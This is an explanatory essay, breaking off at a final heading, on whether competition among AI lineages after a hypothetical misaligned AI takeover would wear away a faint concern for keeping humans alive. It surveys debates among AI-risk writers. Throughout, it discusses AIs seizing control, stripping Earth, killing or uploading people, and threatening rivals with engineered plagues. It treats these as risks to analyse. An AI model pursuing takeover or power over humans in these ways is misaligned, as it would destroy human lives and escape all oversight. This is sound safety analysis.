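# How strongly selection would act against a small AI concern for humans

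## What a small concern for humans is and how selection could remove it

Some researchers think that AI systems could one day take power from humans and use it to pursue goals that nobody meant to give them. Researchers call such systems misaligned. A misaligned AI might still have a faint motive to keep people alive, far too weak to stop it from taking over but strong enough to make it accept a trivial loss for their sake. Such a motive is a residual concern for humans.

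Suppose a civilisation of such AIs controls the solar system and is preparing to colonise the galaxies it can still reach. It could strip Earth for material and surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would kill everyone on Earth. It could instead leave the planet habitable and sunlit, which the main writers on the subject estimate would mean giving up roughly a billionth of its eventual resources or less. Suppose the first AIs do this. Their successors arrive after many rounds of copying and replacement, and they compete with one another for matter and energy. A line of successors that stopped giving up resources to spare Earth would gain a very small advantage over the others, and small advantages can add up over enough generations. Would this one add up to anything before the expansion runs out of room, or would chance outweigh it?

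The question takes for granted that AIs would have some concern for humans, which is a large assumption. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, held that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire problem of aligning it. If he is right, selection has nothing to remove. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in a comment under his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimated a roughly 35 per cent chance that the AIs would care enough, of their own accord, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He also considers AIs that keep humans alive because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, compensates them for it. Compensation would make up for the resources spent, so selection would have less to act against, or nothing. Residual concern here means concern without such compensation.

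### How the question arose

Carl Shulman (2012) first made the argument about creating happy lives, rather than about concern for humans, in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman thought the Locusts would gain almost no advantage, because the Eudaimonians can expand just as hard until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating happy lives. Until then, the only extra thing they need is a stored instruction to change course, which he guessed might slow a probe by a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, the slower probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and uneven distances between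 stars or a few meteorite strikes would outweigh that gap. He added that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so accidental changes to the instruction should be far rarer than mutations in living things.

Sparing Earth is more of a competitive disadvantage than what the Eudaimonians do in Shulman's example. The Eudaimonians wait until the race is over to use resources on what they value, whereas an AI that spares Earth gives up resources near the start, while it and any rivals are still building up their industry.

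The discussion turned to humans in 2023. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued in his essay that an AI with no regard for humans would kill them as a side effect of burning the biosphere for energy or taking the Sun's light. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for early work on training AI from human feedback, replied under the essay, asking for numbers. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. If the gain were that small, even a tiny preference for or against humans would settle what happens to them. In a longer comment on another of Soares's essays that year, Christiano said in a sentence or two that the selection pressure against small levels of kindness was roughly trivial. Soares replied by disputing whether AIs would have a kindness that humans could recognise, but did not address the point about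 selection.

In September 2024, a thread on the online forum LessWrong reprinted the exchange and asked for better arguments on both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, had prompted the thread with an essay arguing that superintelligent AIs would not leave Earth even a little sunlight.

Two posts the next year reached different conclusions. Greenblatt's *Notes*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how many people would die after a takeover. A main reason it gave for expecting many to live was how few resources it would take to keep them alive. Raymond Arnold (2025), in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, assumed a gentle start in which the early AIs treat Earth as a protected zone. He guessed that most biological humans would still die within 10 to 80 years. He argued that AIs would have to stay nice beyond the first few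 generations, and that evolution pushes them the other way.

### A share of resources or a slight preference

Christiano measures this concern, which he calls kindness, as roughly the share of its resources that an agent would spend on giving existing weaker agents what they want. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense tries to work out what the actual cows want and acts on it, at least when that takes almost none of their resources. Merely liking the look of cows doesn't count, since improved cow-shaped objects might satisfy that preference better. The definition doesn't require large sacrifices, and Christiano sets aside AIs that are spiteful or have some other strong preference incompatible with human survival.

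His benchmark is humanity, which in his estimate would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. His earlier reply to Soares equates a trillionth of human resources with about $100 a year. On that scale a billionth is $100,000 a year for the whole species, and a millionth is $100 million. Residual concern has the same unit. An AI with a residual concern of one billionth would give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, and no more. (Survival is only one of the things humans want, and Soares doubts that an AI's version of the rest would be to their taste.)

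"Slight concern" can mean a weak preference or a small share of resources, and the difference is large enough to change the answer. A commenter under Greenblatt's post accused him of sliding from the first to the second. Suppose that preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy that the AIs could otherwise colonise later. That may be only a billionth of the galaxies within reach, but it contains a hundred billion stars. An AI could mildly prefer a universe with humans to the same universe without them, yet prefer a universe with no humans and one more galaxy to either. The commenter compared this with buying fruit. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples five cents, you buy only peaches rather than making apples one per cent of your shopping. On this view, small motivations have no effect by default. They matter only if something else is true of the AI, such as a taste for variety or diminishing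 returns on its other aims.

Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he had always meant caring enough to give between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, and he accepted that a preference of the peaches-and-apples kind would fall short of that. To tell the two apart, he asks what the agent would do if it learned that it was much richer than it had thought. Some agents would still give the same fraction, however much it could now buy. Others would give a smaller fraction, because they had in mind an absolute sum or a ranking of the available options.

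That defines the term but leaves open which kind of concern an AI would have. Greenblatt's evidence comes from people. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to get an additional galaxy. The reply was that caring by shares describes humans well, and perhaps minds that work like a parliament of competing parts, but is a bad fit for a generic agent trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for results). Another participant pointed out that an AI might care about a vast number of other things as much as it cares about humans. On Christiano's measure, the share is whatever remains for humans after every other claim is met, so this is more a reason the share could be too small than a separate objection.

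To work out how selection acts on a small concern for humans, the concern has to be measured as the share of its resources an AI would give up for them. A preference that any spare galaxy outweighs never changes what the AI does about Earth, so it saves nobody and selection does not act against it. A concern that leads the AI to use resources on humans can slow its growth relative to rivals that use none. The size of that disadvantage depends on what the AI actually uses, which may be far less than it would be willing to give up. If an AI would give up a millionth of its resources but sparing Earth takes only a billionth, selection acts on the billionth. Keeping humans in shelters would take fewer resources than sparing Earth, and keeping them as uploads, meaning simulations of their brains on computers, would take fewer still.

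### Selection, chance and two competing lineages

Natural selection acts on any population whose members differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer successors because of them. It does not require genes. Among AIs, the competitors are lineages. A lineage is an AI and all its copies and successors. A generation is one round of copying or replacement in which lineages can gain or lose share of the population.

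The first requirement is variation, meaning that some lineages have the residual concern and some lack it. If every AI has it at first, the variation must come from goal mutation, which is a change in a successor's goals through a copying error, retraining or deliberate redesign. The second is inheritance, meaning that successors mostly keep their predecessors' goals, which digital copying makes easy. The third is differential reproduction, meaning that a lineage tends to end up with a larger share of resources because it lacks the concern.

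Arnold describes the same mechanism in terms of "grabby" AIs, which try to take as many resources as possible. Perhaps only some AIs are grabby at first, but their descendants will be grabby too, and the grabbier ones will hold more resources. This doesn't require any AI to turn against humans, because each could keep its goals while the uncaring lineages slowly crowd out the rest. But grabbiness and indifference to humans are separate traits. An AI could spare Earth and be as grabby as any rival everywhere else, and selection for grabbiness would then act against its concern for humans only to the extent that sparing Earth slowed it down.

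People sometimes describe training as selection too. Christiano concedes that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a significant liability will eventually stop being kind. Developers could bring this about before any takeover, and kindness might be a far greater disadvantage in their training cases than sparing Earth would be for an established civilisation. Training affects whether the concern exists at the start, which is a separate question from what happens among the AIs' descendants.

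Population geneticists measure the strength of selection by the selection coefficient, written *s*, which is the proportional disadvantage per generation of a lineage with a trait relative to one without it. In an illustrative example with made-up numbers, two lineages each start with half of all resources, and only one uses some of its resources to spare Earth. If *s* is one per cent, the caring lineage grows in each generation to 99 units for every 100 it would have reached without the concern. It holds about 27 per cent of the total after 100 generations and less than one per cent after 500. If *s* is one billionth, it still holds 49.99999 per cent after 500 generations. The gap would keep widening over further generations, so the number of generations matters as much as the size of the disadvantage.

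The account so far leaves out luck. Real lineages would lose probes to dust and settle in poor star systems, and some would happen to be in the right place. Drift is change in how common a trait is that comes from chance, not from the trait's effect on reproduction. Arnold uses "evolutionary drift" more loosely, for the whole process by which later AIs stop caring. The two senses are easy to confuse, but drift in the strict sense has no direction.

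To add drift to the example, suppose the two lineages start with 500 equal territories each. In each generation, every territory goes to the heir of a territory picked at random from the previous generation, with *s* tilting the odds slightly against the caring lineage. Even when *s* is zero, the split drifts away from 500 each, typically by about 16 territories in the first generation, and one lineage holds all 1,000 after about 1,400 generations on average. The caring lineage's chance of being the survivor is about one in 22,000 when *s* is one per cent, about 27 per cent when *s* is one in a thousand, and less than one in a million below 50 per cent when *s* is one in a billion.

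Selection begins to outweigh chance when *s* is around one divided by the size of the population, which in this example is one in a thousand. A trait whose disadvantage is well below that is effectively neutral, meaning its effect on reproduction is so small that chance matters more than selection. This gives the trait only limited protection, because the caring lineage in the example still dies out half of the time, almost entirely through bad luck.

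Real populations are rarely as orderly as 1,000 equal territories, so biologists use an effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. It can be far smaller than the actual population. If a trillion probes all take their goals from one of ten master versions, which goals spread depends on what happens to those ten, and the effective size is much nearer to ten than to a trillion. For a disadvantage of one billionth per generation, selection would begin to outweigh chance only in an effective population of about a billion or more.

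Giving up a billionth of all the resources an AI will ever own could still put it at a disadvantage of much more than one billionth per generation. Christiano made an exception for AIs in conflict with one another, where moving a couple of days faster gains the group very little but can win one party a much larger share of the total. A caring lineage in that position could face a large *s* in the generation that decides the contest, even though sparing Earth would take a negligible share of the resources of a civilisation without rivals.

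## The view that selection is too weak to matter

Christiano treats conflict of that kind as a special case. In general he expects competition to leave small amounts of kindness alone, because an AI gives up so little by having them. In his 2023 exchange with Soares, he used this claim to set aside the argument that powerful minds will be ruthless because selection favours ruthless minds. If he is right that selection barely acts on so slight a preference, evolutionary reasoning can't settle whether a mind has it. That would then depend on accidents of how the mind formed and on inductive bias, which is the tendency of a learning process to produce some kinds of mind rather than others when several would do the task equally well.

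### Leftover preferences

Humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, and Christiano thinks they easily show this much concern for others. One case is weak evidence, but he trusts it more than guesses about what a typical mind would be like. He adds that a mind with many loosely connected preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Training may also favor kindness, because developers train models to imitate people in settings where being kind to humans is a good strategy. He thinks evolution gave people stronger reasons to be unkind than training gives models.

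Christiano did find one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling, as he summarises it. Evolution shaped humans while they were dumb, and if it had kept optimising them as they got smarter, they would eventually have stopped being so kind. Developers do keep optimising AIs as they get smarter. Christiano accepts this mechanism, but only where kindness puts the AI at a disadvantage on the cases it trains on. His concession about long training therefore covers only cases where kindness is a serious liability, and it does not affect his claim about tiny amounts of kindness.

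He doesn't say how many generations or how large a population he has in mind, and whether a disadvantage is trivial depends on both. Selection too weak to remove a slight preference would also be too weak to maintain it. Suppose copying errors or careless retraining deleted the concern from one lineage in every hundred per generation, and nothing ever put it back. After 500 generations, fewer than one lineage in a hundred would still have it, even if it had never put any of them at a disadvantage. So the view requires accurate copying of goals as well as a small disadvantage. Shulman had argued for both eleven years earlier.

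### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

Shulman was responding to a worry that the economist Robin Hanson called "burning the cosmic commons". Colonists in a race might use up whole solar systems to travel very slightly faster, and if the fastest always win, almost everything within reach ends up as fuel. Shulman compared his two civilisations to find out how much caring about anything besides speed would slow a colonist down.

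Shulman assumed that the fastest way to spread is by self-replicating probes, which arrive at a star, build factories and launch more probes. Such a probe has to carry an AI, star maps and a large store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to start creating happy lives once the expansion is over might add a billionth to that. The instruction need not spell out the goal, because it could just be to obey orders that follow behind the frontier. Engines, shielding and manufacturing equipment could also outweigh the data by orders of magnitude. If the data accounts for about a thousandth of the probe's mass, adding a billionth to the data slows the probe by about a trillionth, which is Shulman's figure.

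The resulting lag, a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years, is about a four-hundredth of the distance from the Sun to the nearest star, and Shulman expected random noise to swamp it. But noise larger than the penalty does not by itself make the penalty harmless, because the noise affects both sides while the penalty slows only one. Given enough distance, the slower side must lose. Shulman conceded that if unclaimed resources went on forever, any speed penalty would be too much. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken virtually everything except perhaps a sphere some billions of light-years across. The expansion of the universe prevents this. Distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so a civilisation can only ever reach those within a few billion light-years,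 and the race ends long before a penalty of a trillionth produces a significant lag. This is the strongest step in the argument, because it limits how long selection has to work and doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions.

Shulman's point about error-corrected copying addresses the other danger, that the Eudaimonians' own probes might turn into Locusts on the way. Error correction guards against accidental changes, but not against a probe that decides to rewrite its own goals or designs a successor with different ones.

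A Locust might still gain an advantage by burning resources that the Eudaimonians would rather keep. Locusts that fell behind the frontier could dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice forward, briefly increasing the frontier's speed by a trillionth. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would do such things too, early on, wherever the gain exceeded the waste. The gain shrinks as the universe fills up, since fewer colonies are left to found, and anyone who wants something besides speed has no reason to burn the last systems reached.

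The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”*, is less sure. He imagines a colonist that arrives in a galaxy and burns it for a one per cent boost on the way to the next. A paperclip maximiser (a stock example of an AI with a pointless goal) would agree to a truce, because it wants galaxies for making paperclips, but Locusts would refuse, because they want to burn resources. Carlsmith says that how bad this would be depends on the physics of space travel, in which he claims no expertise. Shulman's trillionth is the penalty for carrying an instruction, and one per cent is ten billion times larger. The penalty for declining to burn a galaxy could therefore be much larger than Shulman's if burning it gave that much speed.

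Hanson replied under Shulman's post and largely agreed. He wrote that a group controlling a large fraction of the initial frontier can end up with a large fraction of whatever remains unburned, provided it is patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else and to use star systems only once those systems are too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought that would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

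Hanson's point about the initial frontier matters as much as his point about patience, because patience only preserves the share a group already has. If lineages that care about humans hold a thousandth of the frontier at the start, perfect patience leaves them with about a thousandth at the end.

Another commenter doubted that colonists could defend what they had captured without putting everything into weapons. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help the defender, and that an owner under threat could use up its resources quickly instead of saving them. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space, since whoever arrives first can protect a system with a small fraction of what an attacker would have to send. But the same commenter said the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets.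 Carlsmith is wary of how confident people are on this point.

### Competing first and caring later

In the 2024 thread on LessWrong, Greenblatt made a similar argument about AIs in general. He suggested that selection ultimately favours "mostly caring about long run power", and an AI can care mostly about that and slightly about something else. While it is competing, such an AI would do whatever keeps it powerful, just as a rival with no other aims would, so its small concern for humans would survive. Eli Tyre, whose argument he was answering, had granted in a footnote that patient and highly capable AIs could postpone acting on their values.

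Another participant objected that Darwinian contests often eliminate those who plan for the long run, because everyone has to survive the short run first. Greenblatt replied that an AI able to understand this objection would protect its short-term survival as a means to its long-term ends. He also narrowed his claim to say only that selection would not remove AIs that mostly care about long-run power, and he had no strong view on whether other kinds would last. He conceded that if selection went on forever, every surviving system would have to behave much like one that cares only about power. This concession matters little to someone hoping to create happiness later, but it matters more for humans, because a system that behaves exactly like a pure power-seeker would also treat Earth as one would.

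The underlying theory goes back at least to 2013, when Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* argued that natural selection favours patience rather than self-interest. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Both have reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves, and they need not act differently until they start using those resources. Christiano gave two reasons why nature doesn't look like this. Animals don't plan backwards from distant outcomes, so evolution could only give them drives that lead directly to survival and reproduction. Values also change through reproduction, because children don't simply inherit their parents' aims, much as a foundation's values slowly drift towards those of the people it can hire. Machines that plan far ahead and copy their goals intact would have neither limitation,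 so selection should not discriminate between their values at all, only between their time preferences. Agents who care about the distant future would end up with most of the influence over it, just as patient investors earn more and end up with most of the wealth.

A commenter doubted that AIs would become patient planners with stable values in time. Many AI researchers preferred designs he called "heuristic soup", and a planner with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against them, even if it could last without competitors. Christiano thought an agent unable to reason about the future would be a weak competitor in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. That exception is most of the problem for humans, because the early AIs will decide what happens to Earth and are the least likely to be patient and stable.

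Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, turned the idea into a general principle. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. He doubted that it is strictly true and listed eleven ways it could fail. One of them, that some agents spend resources on things other than influence, applies directly to an AI that spares Earth. If humans held 99 per cent of resources and put a tenth of them into shaping the future, while an unaligned AI held one per cent and put in everything, the AI might end up with ten per cent of the influence. Christiano called this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied in the comments that even a one-time advantage could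 mean losing much of the value of the universe.

Dai's objection is strong when humans divert nine-tenths of their resources, but much weaker when an AI diverts a billionth of its own. Sparing Earth would also set an AI back mostly at the start, by delaying it. After that, the AI goes without one planet and some sunlight, which become an ever smaller share of its holdings as it spreads to other stars. If so, its disadvantage would be largest in the first generations and fall towards zero, and the example of the two lineages, which assumes a constant disadvantage in every generation, overstates how strongly selection would act.

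### People now alive cannot wait

Shulman's argument is hard to apply to Earth because it relies on postponement. An AI could wait ten billion years to create happy lives, but people would not last long on a planet without sunlight. Christiano defined kindness as concern for the weak agents that actually exist. This is what would make it valuable to humans, but it also means an AI could not let them die and make up for it by creating other people later.

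Christiano's argument about patience has a similar gap. He predicts that preferences about the near term will lose influence to preferences about the far future, and a wish to keep eight billion particular people alive through an industrial explosion is at least partly a preference about the near term. But *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists impatience among the reasons a small motivation might fail to save anyone, since an impatient AI could value avoiding a month's delay at far more than a millionth of everything it stands to gain. The patient AIs that selection favours would mind the delay least, as long as no rival used the month to get ahead.

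Shulman's point about burning resources also supports the opposite conclusion when applied to Earth. He expected colonists to spare the last systems they reached, because burning those would no longer help anyone found new colonies. But Earth and the Sun are the first resources the AIs would have, and everything they build later would depend on them, so material taken from Earth would help more in the race to found colonies than material taken from almost anywhere else.

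The Eudaimonians and the Locusts also start from separate places, so a slight lag only moves the border between them a little, whereas AIs that share a solar system would leave from the same place for the same stars. Christiano and Greenblatt both guess that sparing Earth would delay an AI by something like a month. At close to the speed of light, that puts it about a twelfth of a light-year behind. The gap wouldn't grow with distance, as it would for a slower probe, but a rival that left on time would tend to arrive everywhere a month earlier.

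How much this matters depends on how unpredictable the journeys are. Suppose a caring AI and an uncaring one each send a probe to the same star, the caring one's probe leaves a month later, and chance shifts each arrival time independently along a bell curve. If the typical shift is ten years, the caring AI gets there first about 49.8 per cent of the time. If the typical shift is one week, it gets there first about once in a thousand times. Shulman's reliance on noise therefore seems sound for distant galaxies, where errors have billions of years to build up, but much weaker for the nearest stars, where the rest of the expansion starts.

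Greenblatt described a harder case in his 2024 comment. If AIs race without being able to coordinate, their industry might heat the planet until the oceans boil, and humans would then need huge shelters to survive. In an all-out race, an AI with only a millionth or a billionth of its concern directed at humans might not be able to spare the resources to build them. He was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before things got that far.

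An AI that keeps humans alive also gives its rivals something to threaten. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans among the ways good values could be at a disadvantage, and Christiano's 2019 essay describes an AI that threatens to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems humans need, which gives it leverage over agents who care about people. Both authors mean agents that care a great deal about humans. An AI with a residual concern of one billionth would refuse any ransom above a billionth of its resources, so nobody could extort much from it. This would protect the humans less than the AI, because a rival might carry out the threat anyway.

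An AI could get round the deadline by keeping people in shelters, or in some stored form, until later. Shelters come closest to ordinary survival, but they would have to run throughout the race, so they would reduce the early burden without postponing it. Storing people to revive later would postpone nearly all of it. Christiano calls that option workable but says most people would be very unhappy to need it. Scanning brains and keeping the data until there is computing power to spare would be closer still to Shulman's stored instruction. As a rough illustration, if one scan takes a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and a gram of storage holds a petabyte, the scans of eight billion people would weigh about 8,000 tonnes. That is negligible for a civilisation able to dismantle planets, and the archive would not have to travel with the probes. The AI would still have to scan everyone before its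 industry made Earth unlivable.

Many people would not regard being uploaded as survival. Soares told Christiano that most people he meets doubt an upload would be them, and would count the destruction of their bodies as death even if a copy ran later. Greenblatt's *Notes* likewise counts an upload as a death unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection. Christiano agreed that the distinction matters for an AI that would give up only a trillionth of its resources, but thought that if it would give up a billionth, humans would not have to die at all. Postponement therefore works best for uploading, the outcome people are least sure they would survive. The case that an AI would keep Earth habitable has to rest on the early sacrifice being small enough for the AI to make while it still has rivals.

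## The view that competition would wear the concern away

Living people cannot wait for the race to end, so a concern for them has to last through the years when AIs compete hardest. Eli Tyre argued in the 2024 thread that a very small concern probably would not last that long. He began with humans, who pursue many aims besides leaving descendants but in his view have not escaped natural selection. It still favours people who want children, and would favour anyone who wanted hundreds of them through sperm donation. He expects selection to reassert itself unless people jointly decide otherwise.

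He expects the same of AIs. There will be a great many of them, and they will differ in how much they care about humans and how careful they are about the new AIs they build. They will compete for resources, and those that are good at seizing resources and tend to build successors that are also good at it will multiply. After many generations, the whole population will hold whichever values spread best in the early days, and those values will shape the universe from then on. Tyre doubts that selection would favour caring about humans for their own sake. A tiny concern would therefore save people only if the AIs from which the later civilisation descends had it, and if AIs learned to coordinate well enough to stop the competition before many generations had passed.

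Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligent AIs never learned to coordinate. It would be stupid for them to burn up the resources they are competing for, and they might avoid this by merging their goals or by handing decisions to code that all of them had checked. He worries about how much selection happens before they do. He makes exceptions for AIs that postpone acting on their values, and for a single AI so far ahead that it has no rivals.

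The premise that small concerns go first has the least support. Tyre wrote that "minute slivers of caring" are particularly likely to erode, but he didn't explain why, and selection would normally have the opposite effect. An AI that gives a tenth of its resources to humans falls behind much faster than one that gives a billionth, so competition should remove large concerns long before small ones. Arnold mentions a better reason in passing, which is that AIs might care about something without caring whether their successors do, and then they would do nothing to preserve it. An AI with a strong concern for humans would check that each new version shared it, whereas one that would give up only a billionth of its resources for them has little reason to check. Small concerns might therefore disappear first through neglect, but this could happen just as easily to an AI with no rivals, so it isn't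 an effect of competition.

Another participant in the thread suggested that coordination might even leave AIs less kind. If a tiny concern for humans barely slows an AI down, some uncoordinated AIs may keep it because nobody had reason to remove it, while AIs that coordinate might remove it on purpose.

### When the free resources run out

Tyre's argument reappeared in October 2025 in the comments on *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, in which Arnold had reached a similar conclusion from more optimistic assumptions. Arnold was writing for people who expect civilisation to muddle through, so he assumed much of what they hope for. In his scenario, governments fail to agree on a halt, but superintelligent AIs have a fair chance of being somewhat nice. Developers learn useful lessons from AIs near human level, keep some control over smarter ones, and build defences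 against any AI that tries to improve itself explosively. They never fully solve alignment, though, and groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs eventually dominate the solar system. Arnold compares this with *Accelerando*, a novel in which the AI economy becomes too fast and too clever for ordinary humans to take part in. He considers the starting assumptions very unrealistic, and wanted to show that most people would probably lose even if all of them held.

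At first nobody needs Earth, because the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter and energy. Defence may also have the advantage over attack. But the unclaimed resources eventually run out. Arnold pictures a time when AIs have turned everything in the solar system except Earth into computing hardware and have sent probes to seize the rest of the universe. From then on, an AI can grow locally only by taking from others. He doubts that Earth's defences, however good, could hold against whoever grabbed whole stars and galaxies first. His argument requires only one lineage to be that grabby. A commenter noted that if someone could defend a region against any attacker, humans would lose the rest of the universe but keep their lives.

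Arnold illustrates the temptation with Factorio, a game about building industry on an alien planet. He tried hard not to harm the native creatures, but the only oil he could find was in the middle of one of their colonies. He eventually found another field, after losing a lot of time. A video game is no evidence about AIs, as Arnold more or less acknowledges by turning next to the history of empires. But the colony wasn't in the way until his factory needed oil, so the story shows how sparing something can come to mean giving up more, even when the thing itself hasn't changed.

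Arnold also expects this to happen quickly, because he thinks events near the limits of intelligence would move hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to. If the AIs that still care about humans put off an agreement for one year, the delay could amount to centuries or millennia of subjective time, enough for several generations of replicators to evolve. He agrees that superintelligent AIs could probably coordinate to stop the process, and he would count that as a solution, but he thinks they have to do it while those who care are still dominant.

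He calls the upper end of his 10-to-80-year range very unrealistic. The outcome he has in mind also includes more than extermination. People might die out gradually, be uploaded with only ambiguous consent, or escape into deep space in habitats that AIs later consume. The title of his essay is starker than his argument, which he offers as a moderately confident guess with "tons of model uncertainty".

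The idea that kindness depends on a temporary surplus comes from Hanson. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), he asked whether people's descendants would want what people want now or whether evolutionary pressure would change them. He sketched an answer in his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*. He thought distant descendants would resemble distant ancestors, living near subsistence in a fragmented world with slow growth and behaving in ways well adapted to it. The present is the odd period in between. Wealth has grown faster than population for a few centuries, so rich people can act on values that do nothing for their survival or reproduction. Arnold adds that this surplus lets people look after outsiders.

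In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives two reasons why the present slack may not last. The first, from Hanson, is that if there is a limit to the wealth anyone can get from a fixed stock of resources, income per head must stop growing, and the population may then grow until people are poor again. The second is that selection will have time to take full effect if technological progress slows down. Technology now changes so fast that an institution ideal for one level of technology becomes obsolete before it can spread everywhere.

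Assadi's second reason fits badly with Arnold's timetable. Arnold expects selection to wear the concern away in the decades after AIs take off, which would presumably see the fastest technological change in history. During that time, a lineage with a much better reactor would beat one without it, however much either cared about humans. Selection against a slight concern should become more effective later, once every lineage has the best reactor and only small differences are left.

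### At the frontier

The most exact version of the argument predates the essay on the dream time by more than a decade. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and then launch "seeds" towards new ones. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the expansion has gone on long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the front behave.

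Suppose a colony at the leading edge launches N seeds, and it takes A launches on average for one seed to survive the journey. Each colony then leaves an average of N/A successors. If N/A is above one, a colony could launch a little sooner, or send its seeds a little farther, and still replace itself while pulling ahead of its neighbours. Its descendants would then become the new leading edge. Colonies can keep trading growth for speed in this way until N/A falls to one. At that point colonists advance at the highest average speed they can sustain, and on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another.

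A colonist at such a frontier must put all its resources into speed. Giving up even a billionth of them for humans would eventually put its descendants behind. But Hanson's result describes the end state of this process, and he assumes there has been enough time to reach it. The result doesn't show how long selection would take to eliminate a colonist that is slower by a billionth. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, so there are many generations and evolution could have a large influence. Long-range colonisation involves few generations.

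In Hanson's model, very few colonists would stay far behind the frontier, and the stragglers would hurry to catch up, so an expansion could leave lone inhabited systems among vast unused resources. He offered this as a possible reason why Earth looks untouched. It gives little reassurance about an AI takeover, because that expansion would start from Earth instead of passing it by. In two cases he worked out, colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not launch seeds until growth at home had slowed, which suggests that they would make heavy use of the solar system first. Hanson thought this might apply to the first colonists if they already had those preferences, or if they wanted their descendants to be the ones that selection favours. The AIs that first decided what to do with Earth might not meet either condition. Even if they spared it, their successors would have to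 keep sparing it, and selection would have had longer to act on those successors.

Ten years later, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome would depend on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Tyre's second condition applies the same idea to AIs.

### Domestic and feral AIs

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally in 2023 that natural selection favours selfish AIs, meaning AIs that tend to spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Much of his case concerns the period before any takeover, when companies and armed forces choose which AIs to use. An AI with a rule against breaking the law has fewer options than one with a rule against getting caught, so the second will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy it. Hendrycks also imagines an extreme case in which AIs can edit their own values, and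 those that come to value only their own propagation outcompete the rest.

He also considered the processes that sustain altruism in nature and concluded that they would leave humans out. Animals return favours, but humans would soon have nothing to offer that an AI could not get elsewhere. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of only AIs would do better than one that also had to support humans. Animals help their relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. This last point is an application of Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper gives up. If their relatedness is zero, it never does. However, the rule gives only the direction of selection. Selection would act against both an AI that gives up half its resources and one that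 gives up a billionth, but it would be half a billion times weaker against the second.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Dog breeding also involves variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people kill dogs that attack them or stop those dogs from breeding. Selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody guides it. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard they think AIs have been domesticated so far. GPT-4 did not give rise to GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army could select them for lethality, much as some people have bred dogs to fight.

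A takeover would end domestication as Boudry and Friederich define it, because humans would no longer decide which AIs get copied. They accept this, and agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AIs "go feral" and compete for resources without supervision. But they also have an argument that does not rely on humans. AIs that understand their own situation could plan their own evolution, and Boudry and Friederich ask why minds far above the human level would let a blind and bumbling process decide what they become.

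An AI might plan its own successors perfectly and still have no control over its rivals' successors. If the rivals grow faster, its share shrinks, however carefully both sides designed their successors. Boudry and Friederich recognise this difficulty in markets, where companies full of intelligent people can together produce results that none of them intended. They answer that customers, regulators and liability laws can reward safety, as happened with aviation and nuclear power. After a takeover, the AIs would have to create such institutions among themselves. The objection is therefore only a reason to expect coordination, which Tyre also expects, and it doesn't establish whether coordination would come early enough.

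Their point about borrowing is stronger. In most of biology, traits pass from parents to offspring. Engineers also copy good ideas from competitors, and AIs could do the same, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection. For a small concern, borrowing could matter a good deal. A lineage that cares about humans could copy a rival's faster engine without copying its indifference to them, so the concern would not disappear just because the engine's inventor lacked it.

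### Values that competition creates

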